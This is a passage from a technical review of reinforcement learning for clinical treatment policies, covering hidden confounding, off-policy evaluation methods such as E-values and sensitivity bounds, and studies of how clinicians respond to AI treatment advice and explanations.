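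Rhee also trained a new policy for each reward, so the gains come from different policies. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the patients under the policy trained on the standard reward and 2.5% under the one trained after the subtraction. The second policy probably stayed closer to what doctors did, which would limit how much it could gain or lose. Scoring one fixed policy with both rewards would show how much this matters.

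Finally, the original gain may have been an estimation error. For the standard reward, the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation and from a method that combines a value function with importance weights differed by 0.055, more than five times the largest three-month gain. Prognosis explains about 70% of the variation in Rankin scores, and a network's errors in fitting this variation can look like differences between drugs. Subtracting prognosis leaves less variation to fit, and the two estimates then differed by only 0.007.

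A simpler analysis in the same study also points to estimation error. Rhee fitted one outcome model to patients who received a statin and another to those who did not, then compared their predictions. The apparent benefit of statins fell from 0.0355 to 0.0088 when Rhee subtracted the predicted score. This analysis involved no policy. The outcome models used nearly all of the prognosis model's features, so the subtraction would have changed almost nothing if they had fitted the data perfectly. The size of the fall is uncertain because another appendix reports a raw benefit of 0.006 Rankin points in the same number of patients, while 0.0355 corresponds to 0.21 points.

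The test is still useful because nobody should trust a gain that disappears after a change that ought to be harmless. It detects unreliable estimates but cannot by itself show that confounding is the cause.

### What SHAP could check

Subtracting a prognosis is safe only if the prognosis doesn't already include the benefit of treatment. Rhee removed the six treatment columns before training the prognosis model, then used SHAP to check for this and found no treatment variables among the 20 most important features. This is weak reassurance, because SHAP could not have ranked columns that the model wasn't trained on.

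Other features can also be proxies for a treatment. The baseline features predicted who would receive a statin with an AUC of 0.84, so Rhee estimates that the subtraction may have removed up to 27% of a true effect. Correcting for this would raise the gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, still less than 3% of the one-point improvement that Rhee considers the smallest that matters to patients.

SHAP could be more useful for ranking the features included in the prognosis model but not in the policy's state. Features that rank high and also predict treatment are possible hidden confounders. Researchers could add them to the state, retrain the policy and check whether the gain remains.

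The results may not carry over to sepsis. In the stroke data, 98.3% of the state's features were the same at both decisions, so the policy faced close to a single choice. The hospitals were all specialised centres in one country and mostly followed guidelines, which leaves little room for improvement. The drugs mainly prevent further strokes, and disability after three months is a poor measure of that.

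### How much hidden confounding a result can withstand

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, notes that reinforcement learning models for sepsis assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". Researchers can instead ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. The *E-value* answers this for a risk ratio RR, the factor by which a treatment appears to change the probability of an outcome:

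$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

If a treatment appears to double the chance of recovery, the E-value is $E = 2 + \sqrt 2 \approx 3.4$. A hidden factor could explain the whole effect if it were associated with both treatment and recovery by risk ratios of 3.4 each, after adjusting for the recorded features. A high E-value is reassuring because a hidden factor would need strong associations with treatment and recovery to explain the effect.

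Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101, which raised no alarm. Rhee's explanation is that E-values concern confounders outside the data, whereas this confounding came through the reward. But the calculation itself is a more likely culprit. It takes the risk ratio to be

$$RR = \exp\left(\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{standard error}}\right),$$

which turns a gain of 0.06 Rankin points into a risk ratio of about 9.4. The result depends on how precise the estimate is, and not only on how large it is. Treating all 15 evaluation runs as independent, instead of only three, raises the E-value to 302 for the same gain. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives too high a value.

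A common approximation converts an effect on a continuous outcome to a risk ratio by dividing it by the standard deviation between patients (1.7 Rankin points here), multiplying by 0.91 and taking the exponential. This gives a risk ratio of about 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2, so very weak confounding could explain the gain. Elsewhere in the study, Rhee reports E-values of 1.36 and 1.43 for the effects of two changes in drug treatment and accepts that modest confounding could explain both.

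E-values suit a single treatment decision. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, extend the idea to policies. They consider two patients with the same recorded history $h$ but different hidden characteristics $u$ and $u'$, and assume a limit $\Gamma$ on how much the odds of treatment $a$ over treatment $a'$ can differ between them:

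$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h,u)}{\pi_b(a \mid h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h,u')} \le \Gamma.$$

When $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding. The next step is to calculate the best and worst values the new policy could have under the limit set by $\Gamma$.

The hypothetical worlds A and C show what such a limit can settle. In both, 54% of treated and 76% of untreated patients survived, but the drug helped in world A and harmed in world C. Clinicians in world A treated 90% of frail and 10% of robust patients, so the odds were 9 and 1/9 and $\Gamma$ was 81. In world C they treated 60% and 40%, so $\Gamma$ was 2.25. Hidden confounding could explain the entire difference in survival only if $\Gamma$ were at least

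$$\frac{0.76/0.24}{0.54/0.46} \approx 2.7.$$

If a hospital could establish that no hidden factor changed the odds more than 2.7-fold, withholding the drug would be the right policy. If a hidden factor could have changed them by more than that, the records are not enough to determine whether withholding it is right.

Repeated decisions make the problem much worse. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment does nothing and a hidden factor alone determines the outcome. Suppose half of all patients survive and $\Gamma$ is 2, so that in each window clinicians treat 59% of the patients who will survive and 41% of those who will die. After five windows, 85% of the patients who were treated every time have survived, compared with 15% of those who were never treated. After 20 windows, the usual maximum in the sepsis records, the figures are 99.9% and 0.1%, so off-policy evaluation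 would strongly favor the treatment even though it has no effect.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that hidden factors affected only one decision, at a known time. The records contain the outcomes of patients who received the treatment the new policy would have chosen at that point. For the other patients, the method uses the worst outcomes that $\Gamma$ permits.

They tested this in a simulation of sepsis with up to five decisions, in which a hidden factor influenced only whether clinicians gave antibiotics at the start. The simulated $\Gamma$ was 5. The method supported the conclusion that starting antibiotics was better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, whereas a cruder bound stopped supporting it at 1.75.

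In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, standard evaluation rated the worse of two policies higher, and the bounds showed that confounding with a $\Gamma$ of 2 could explain that policy's apparent advantage.

Assuming that only one decision is confounded may be reasonable for the first dose of antibiotics, but not for several days of fluids and vasopressors, because a family's agreement to comfort care, for example, affects every later dose. The method also depends on importance weights, and Namkoong and colleagues found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps.

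The bounds show how fragile a result is but do not detect a confounder, and someone has to choose a plausible $\Gamma$. An explanation tool can help with that choice by measuring how strongly recorded features influenced clinicians' decisions. If the odds of receiving a vasopressor differed threefold between patients who differed only in lactate, a reviewer would need a good reason to assume that no unrecorded sign of illness mattered as much.

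### Disagreement between models that fit the records

Pace and colleagues don't set a limit on hidden confounding in advance. They train several models, each with its own hidden variable, structure and starting assumptions, to represent different compatible worlds. The variance of their estimates for a treatment serves as a measure of delphic uncertainty, and Q-learning then subtracts a penalty from that treatment's value:

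$$Q'_{\text{target}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_w\bigl(Q_w(s,a)\bigr).$$

Here $w$ labels the models and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy therefore avoids treatments whose value depends heavily on what was hidden.

In a sepsis simulation, Pace and colleagues hid whether patients had diabetes, though the simulated clinicians knew it. The disagreement was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment for which diabetes status confounded the results. It grew with the strength of the confounding and did not shrink with more data.

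They also used records of over 33,000 intensive care stays and withheld up to 14 known variables from the learning algorithms. They then used these variables in the evaluation to correct for the confounding they had created. The table shows some of the policies' scores. Higher is better, and the margins of error are about one point. The second column gives the largest factor by which the withheld variables changed the probability of a treatment. This is a ratio of probabilities, so it is not directly comparable with the odds ratio of Namkoong and colleagues.

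| Withheld variables | Largest ratio | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The penalty helped when the withheld variables had strongly influenced treatment, and made little difference otherwise. But the scores correct only for the variables the researchers withheld. Pace and colleagues note that the records also lack important facts such as medical history, and these gaps could bias every number in the table.

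Six clinicians also compared policies on simulated patients, without knowing which policy was which. They judged whether the actions of the new policy, or those of conservative Q-learning, were better than those of behaviour cloning. Pace and colleagues report that the ratings support their method when there is confounding. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain this, because it would have favoured behaviour cloning, which imitates clinicians. But the clinicians were predicting which actions would work, and the study did not check their predictions against patient outcomes.

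By the two-worlds argument, worlds A and B would produce the same disagreement between models, although only world A has a hidden confounder. Disagreement can be a better guide to confounding when a hidden characteristic stays fixed throughout a patient's stay and the state contains everything else that matters, because the characteristic then leaves a pattern across the patient's successive treatments. Low disagreement may also mean only that the models were too similar.

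An explanation tool could make the measure easier to use. For instance, a small surrogate tree fitted to the disagreement would describe the patients for whom the policy's advice depends most on hidden facts. Pace and colleagues found that disagreement was generally highest for the sickest patients, so a hospital might start its chart review with them.

### Outcomes that treatment cannot affect

A *negative control* is a comparison in which researchers know the true effect is zero. They can choose an outcome that the treatment cannot affect or a treatment that cannot affect the outcome. If the analysis still finds an effect, something other than treatment must have produced it.

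Suppose the records in world A also show whether each patient fell in the year before admission, which the policy's state doesn't include, and that 60% of frail and 20% of robust patients did. Among treated patients, 56% had fallen, compared with 24% of untreated patients. The drug can't have caused falls that happened before treatment, so the treated and untreated patients must have differed from the start. In world B, where clinicians choose at random, the percentage would be the same in both groups. Data on earlier falls therefore make it possible to tell the two worlds apart, which was impossible with the original records.

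However, a failed control does not show that the policy's advice is wrong. In world C, 44% of treated and 36% of untreated patients would have had a fall. This difference also reveals confounding, but withholding the drug is correct there. A control can reveal only confounders that affect it, so a history of falls might reveal frailty but not a family's request for limited treatment.

Rhee ran a related check with simulated outcomes that statins did not affect. The analysis still found that statins lowered the Rankin score by 0.026 points (p = 0.04). Rhee calls this bias conservative, but lower scores are better, so the bias seems to favour treatment. It equals about 0.004 on the reward scale, which is more than the +0.0025 gain that remained after both subtractions, although the first figure is for a single drug and the second is for a whole policy.

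An analysis can pass a control and still be confounded. Rhee's analysis of hospitals' adoption of newer anticoagulants passed a placebo check but failed two other checks of robustness to confounding.

Explanation tools can help researchers choose a control. If a tool shows that a sepsis policy withholds vasopressors mainly when earlier doses were falling, comfort care may explain the pattern. Researchers could then test whether vasopressors appear to reduce do-not-resuscitate orders that patients signed before admission, which the drugs could not have affected.

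### Comparison with randomised trials

*The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), a conference abstract, notes that randomised trials of fluids in sepsis found no difference in outcomes between liberal and restrictive strategies. A value function that predicts a large average benefit from liberal fluids in similar patients would therefore be suspect.

The comparison is less helpful for advice tailored to individual patients. An average effect of zero could mean that fluids make no difference to anyone, or that some patients need more and others less. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* aims to predict such individual differences, which a trial's average result cannot confirm. Only a trial that compares the policy with usual care, or one large enough to report on the relevant subgroups, could confirm them.

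The stroke study shows how outside evidence can change how we interpret an estimate. Among patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), the risk of another stroke appeared to be one percentage point higher for those who received anticoagulants (p = 0.019). Rhee warns against believing this result, because the treated patients had had more severe strokes and only 527 patients went without the drugs.

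Apparent agreement with trials also needs careful interpretation. In a registry analysis, Rhee found lower mortality among patients taking two antiplatelet drugs and calls this consistent with two trials, CHANCE and POINT. But those trials mainly found fewer further strokes, which the registry analysis did not find. The trials also enrolled patients with minor strokes or brief warning attacks and started treatment within a day, while the registry analysis classified patients by their prescriptions at discharge.

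Comparing a policy with a trial assumes that the patients, treatments and timing are similar. A surrogate tree can make this easier to check by describing which patients the policy would treat differently from doctors. If those patients all have kidney failure and the trial excluded such patients, its result provides little evidence about the policy's advice.

### Testing a policy at other hospitals

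Confounding depends partly on how clinicians choose treatments, so an estimate may change at a hospital where they choose differently. Suppose a second hospital has the same patients as world A, but its clinicians treat half of the frail patients and half of the robust ones. Survival is 70% with the drug and 60% without it. The drug appeared to lower survival by 22 points at the first hospital but raises it by 10 points at the second, which is a clear warning of possible confounding.

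If the second hospital's clinicians also reserve the drug for frail patients, the misleading 22-point difference will appear there too and look like confirmation. For the same reason, the AI Clinician's high score on records from other American hospitals is limited evidence that it learned treatment effects, since doctors in different hospitals have similar training and respond to similar signs of illness.

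Better overall care may also explain why patients did well when their treatment matched a policy's advice. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* acknowledges this possibility for a learned policy that recommends herbal prescriptions.

A policy can also fail at a new hospital without any confounding. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, studied sepsis prediction models using 216,536 ICU stays from three databases. They note that such models often fail on outside data because it differs from their training data. These models don't choose treatments, but a treatment policy faces the same differences in patients, equipment and recording.

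The change can be even larger when a policy moves to another department. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) uses the AI Clinician to examine whether emergency department data are adequate for such a policy. Our patient's lactate result may not be back when her clinicians choose the first fluids. If the policy gives poor advice at that point, the cause could be the missing result rather than what the policy learned about treatment.

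Explanation tools can help separate clinicians' habits from treatment effects. Researchers could train the same kind of policy at two hospitals and compare what each policy relies on. If the policy relies heavily on the previous dose at a hospital where clinicians rarely change doses, but only slightly at one where they adjust doses often, the policies have probably learned local habits. Researchers would first have to rule out that the difference comes from the patients or from how each hospital records doses.

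Rhee tried to use differences between hospitals as a natural experiment by comparing patients with atrial fibrillation at hospitals that prescribed anticoagulants more or less often. The hospitals' prescribing habits strongly predicted who received the drugs, but 10 of 28 checks showed that the patients differed in other ways. Rhee therefore could not attribute differences in outcomes to the drugs.

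## What clinicians notice when shown an explanation

Analysts run statistical tests on a policy, but clinicians see its advice at the bedside. There, an explanation exposes a fault only if the clinician recognises it.

Suppose a policy lowers our patient's vasopressor dose as her lactate rises, a pattern it learned from patients who had moved to comfort care. Her clinician can reject this advice without looking at the explanation, because guidelines recommend a higher dose. A clinician who does look may notice that high lactate counts towards a lower dose and find that odd. To identify the confounding, the clinician would still have to work out that the pattern came from comfort care.

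Most of the studies below measured whether clinicians rejected bad advice or how much advice changed their decisions. A few recorded whether clinicians noticed an odd feature, but none tested whether they could identify confounding.

### Doctors using the AI Clinician

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* gave 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system a retrained copy of the AI Clinician and asked them to think aloud while treating four patients. The researchers chose moments when the policy's advice differed from what most past clinicians had done. Each clinician treated the first patient without advice and the second with a text recommendation. For the third patient, the recommendation came with a SHAP chart of five features. For the fourth, it came with a chart that ranked five treatments by estimated value and showed how often clinicians had given each one to similar patients.

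On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the feature chart than with words alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the recommended combination of fluid and vasopressor about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation. The conditions always came in the same order, so the ratings may have risen partly because clinicians were getting used to the tool. With only 24 decisions per condition, the study could also have missed a moderate effect on their choices.

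Two clinicians noticed something odd in the feature chart. One had assumed the advice depended on central venous pressure and was surprised to find blood urea nitrogen there instead. The other couldn't see why low blood urea nitrogen would favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the advice.

Readers could not have answered that question from the chart, which showed why the policy had placed the patient in one of its 750 groups but not why it favored a particular treatment for that group. That preference was based on earlier patients' outcomes, which were not used to form the groups. With the same grouping, the chart would have looked the same even if every recorded outcome had been different, so no reader could have found confounding in it.

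*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the AI Clinician with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients, the first four for practice. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw the doses that past clinicians had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or the AI Clinician's dose with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

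The AI Clinician's dose shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL per hour without an explanation and 85 mL per hour with one. For vasopressors, the shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation, so the explanation added no measurable influence. Past clinicians' doses produced somewhat smaller shifts, which were not statistically significant. Because nobody knows the correct doses for these patients, the study can't show whether the doctors moved towards better or worse treatment.

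Several doctors said the features in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to her group's average. If her sodium matched that average exactly, it could head the list even if it had no bearing on the dose. The doctors were right to find such a list unconvincing as a reason for treatment, but their objection was to how the researchers built the explanation and is not evidence of a fault in the policy.

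Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 on average and senior doctors at 1.97.

Explanations have added little in diagnosis too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

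### When researchers made the advice bad

An explanation might still be valuable if it helped clinicians reject bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), using diagnostic models, some of which they had deliberately biased. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the cases came without a model's prediction, to measure each clinician's unaided accuracy. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

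Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the unaided level when they used a standard model with explanations. Accuracy fell 11.3 points below the unaided level when they used a biased model, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

This result is strong evidence about whether clinicians reject bad advice, because the researchers knew which models were biased and had a comparison group without explanations. It is weaker evidence about whether clinicians notice odd features. A clinician might see that an explanation highlights an irrelevant part of an X-ray and still accept the diagnosis, and the accuracy score would not record that she noticed it. Judging a treatment policy is harder, because no later finding shows which treatment was right for a patient.

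*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* tested how clinicians respond to incorrect treatment recommendations, using descriptions of patients who needed an antidepressant. Five specialists scored the drugs for each patient, and the researchers used the lowest-scoring drug as the incorrect recommendation. Clinicians saw correct and incorrect recommendations with different kinds of explanation. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not stop the incorrect recommendations from misleading clinicians.

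Physicians did much better when the advice was extreme. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis. The researchers wrote all the "AI" recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each physician. One unsafe recommendation was to raise vasopressors sharply in a patient with leaky heart valves and elevated blood pressure.

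The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion raises this to 92%. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

Every recommendation in the simulation came with explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped. Physicians probably didn't need an explanation to recognise such extreme doses. A confounded policy may instead recommend a dose one level too low, which is well within the range clinicians normally give.

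### Whether doctors look at the reasons

The physicians in the simulated ward wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked well enough for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted how often the physicians' gaze came to rest (a fixation) on each part of the room. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations with unsafe advice and 704 with safe advice. Most of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

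The researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect a difference of this kind, so the result doesn't show that physicians ignore explanations when advice looks wrong. However, Festor and colleagues also found that unsafe advice did not prompt physicians to recheck the monitor or the patient's chart, which one might expect if they were trying to work out what had gone wrong.

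One of the four explanations showed the three past cases that had supposedly influenced the recommendation most. Physicians rated its usefulness at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. The low rating is discouraging because past cases can help a reader find charts with facts that the model never received. But the experiment's advice was invented, so the cases could not have helped anyone find a real confounder.

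*Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, separated experts' opinions of a prediction from their opinions of the reasons for it. The researchers showed experts five cases that the model had classified correctly. In 71% of the answers, the experts accepted both the prediction and its reasons. In 14% they accepted the prediction but rejected the reasons, and in 15% they rejected the prediction.

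The 14% shows that clinicians sometimes object to a model's reasons even when they agree with its conclusion. A hospital that recorded only whether clinicians followed the advice would miss these objections. However, the ratings don't establish whether the reasons were faulty.

### Better decisions from poor advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians can make good use of poor advice. The study recruited 228 American critical care physicians, most of them academics with at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each saw four to six patients from a set of six difficult cases and chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for each. A panel of five specialists had already scored every plan without seeing the model's advice, and the researchers called the top-scoring plans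 for each patient optimal.

The model finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. This policy scored higher than the clinicians when evaluated by importance sampling on the records of 6,928 other patients. In the six difficult cases, however, the panel usually preferred a different plan.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice, and withheld it for one case to measure unaided decisions.

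| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians chose optimally 56.3% of the time with advice, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the model. But they chose optimally 47.1% of the time without any advice, so most of that difference reflects what they already knew. The increase from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). Physicians did make significantly better decisions when given a single recommendation than when given a list of options to avoid.

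Sivaraman and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing each decision with the advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when unaided. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so they may have relied on some recommendations they should have rejected. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a plan one step away from it, for example by accepting the fluid recommendation and changing the vasopressor. These neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

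Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation* and think that disagreeing with the model prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. Because there were only six cases, the benefit may also depend on how often the best plan happened to be next to the recommended one. Either way, a physician can improve a recommendation by reconsidering the patient, without knowing why the model got it wrong.

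The experiment varied the form of the advice, but no group received explanations of the model. It therefore measured how well physicians use and correct advice, not whether they can notice a suspicious feature or diagnose the cause of a bad recommendation.

Confounding may plausibly explain some of the poor advice, although the study did not test this. The paper's example screen recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors, because similar patients who received this plan had the lowest risk of death. Clinicians tend to wean patients who are already recovering, so the low death rate may be due to the recovery rather than the weaning. The researchers removed one known source of confounding by excluding data recorded under comfort-care orders, and they matched patients on a severity score, but one patient can be improving while another with the same score is getting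 worse.

The screen showed physicians that the advice was based on the outcomes of 100 similar patients, which is enough information to suspect that healthier patients had received the recommended treatment. Afterwards, 158 physicians left written comments. Of these, 23 wanted a causal explanation of the advice and 10 wanted to know which clinical features the model used. No theme in the paper's full list concerns the possibility that the treated patients were healthier. Nobody had asked the physicians to look for this problem, so the comments don't show that they would have missed it.

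### Why a copied habit may be the hardest fault to see

None of these studies tested whether clinicians could find a clinician's habit planted in a policy. Their findings on other advice suggest that a copied habit would be especially hard to notice, but this is an inference.

Clinicians became suspicious mostly when advice departed from normal practice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, eight of the 24 clinicians expected the policy to follow the usual guidelines, and one began to lose trust in it when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low to them. In the 2026 experiment, 14 physicians commented that the advice went against typical practice. Clinicians would not have this reason to look more closely at a policy that repeats a common habit.

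Familiarity can also reassure clinicians. Four of the 24 clinicians liked seeing that others had made the same choice. Another had planned to restart vasopressors but decided against it, partly because few clinicians had done so for similar patients. One said a tool could win clinicians over by showing that it matched their own decisions 95% of the time. A policy cloned from that clinician's records might reach 95% whether or not those decisions had helped patients.

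An explanation may not break the spell, because the features behind a copied habit are the ones that clinicians themselves go by.

The standards that researchers use to judge treatment advice also fail to reveal habits that clinicians share. Specialists decided which antidepressants were wrong and which sepsis plans were optimal, and Festor and colleagues designed their unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians. If the specialists on a panel share a useless habit, they will score it as good treatment, and the experiment will count a physician who follows it as correct.

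However, clinicians may be able to detect a habit that they don't share. Three of the 24 clinicians worried that showing what others had done would steer novices towards common mistakes. Two thought the AI Clinician sometimes recommended too much fluid, partly because they believed many of their colleagues overused fluids. Practice also varies more than the word "habit" suggests, since unaided physicians in the 2026 experiment chose an average of 7.7 different plans for the same patient. Habits that nearly everyone shares, such as those set by a hospital's protocol, are probably the hardest to notice, though a clinician from a hospital with a different protocol might notice them more easily.

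A clinician who suspects that a policy copied colleagues' habits can also be wrong about the cause. If the AI Clinician recommended too much fluid, the reason could just as easily be confounded outcomes as a copied habit.

Clinicians may be better at recognising hidden confounders, because they know what they look at before choosing a treatment. Eleven of the 24 said they would gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether fluid was likely to help, or by using ultrasound. Three wanted to know how ill the patient looked. Past clinicians presumably used such observations to choose treatments, and the observations probably also predict survival. The clinicians cited this missing information as a reason to trust their own judgement over the policy's. To recognise it as confounding, they would also have had to see that it could have distorted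 what the policy learned.

To test whether clinicians can take that step, researchers could plant a confounder in the night-shift experiment outlined earlier and ask clinicians what in the records might have produced the policy's advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a different test, in which doctors received insulin doses with shuffled explanations. That test can show whether a false explanation misleads doctors, but a confounded policy can come with an entirely accurate explanation.

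The experiment would also need a group of clinicians who saw only the advice and a list of the recorded variables. If this group named the confounder as often as the clinicians who saw the explanation, the clinicians' knowledge of the ward would account for the result.
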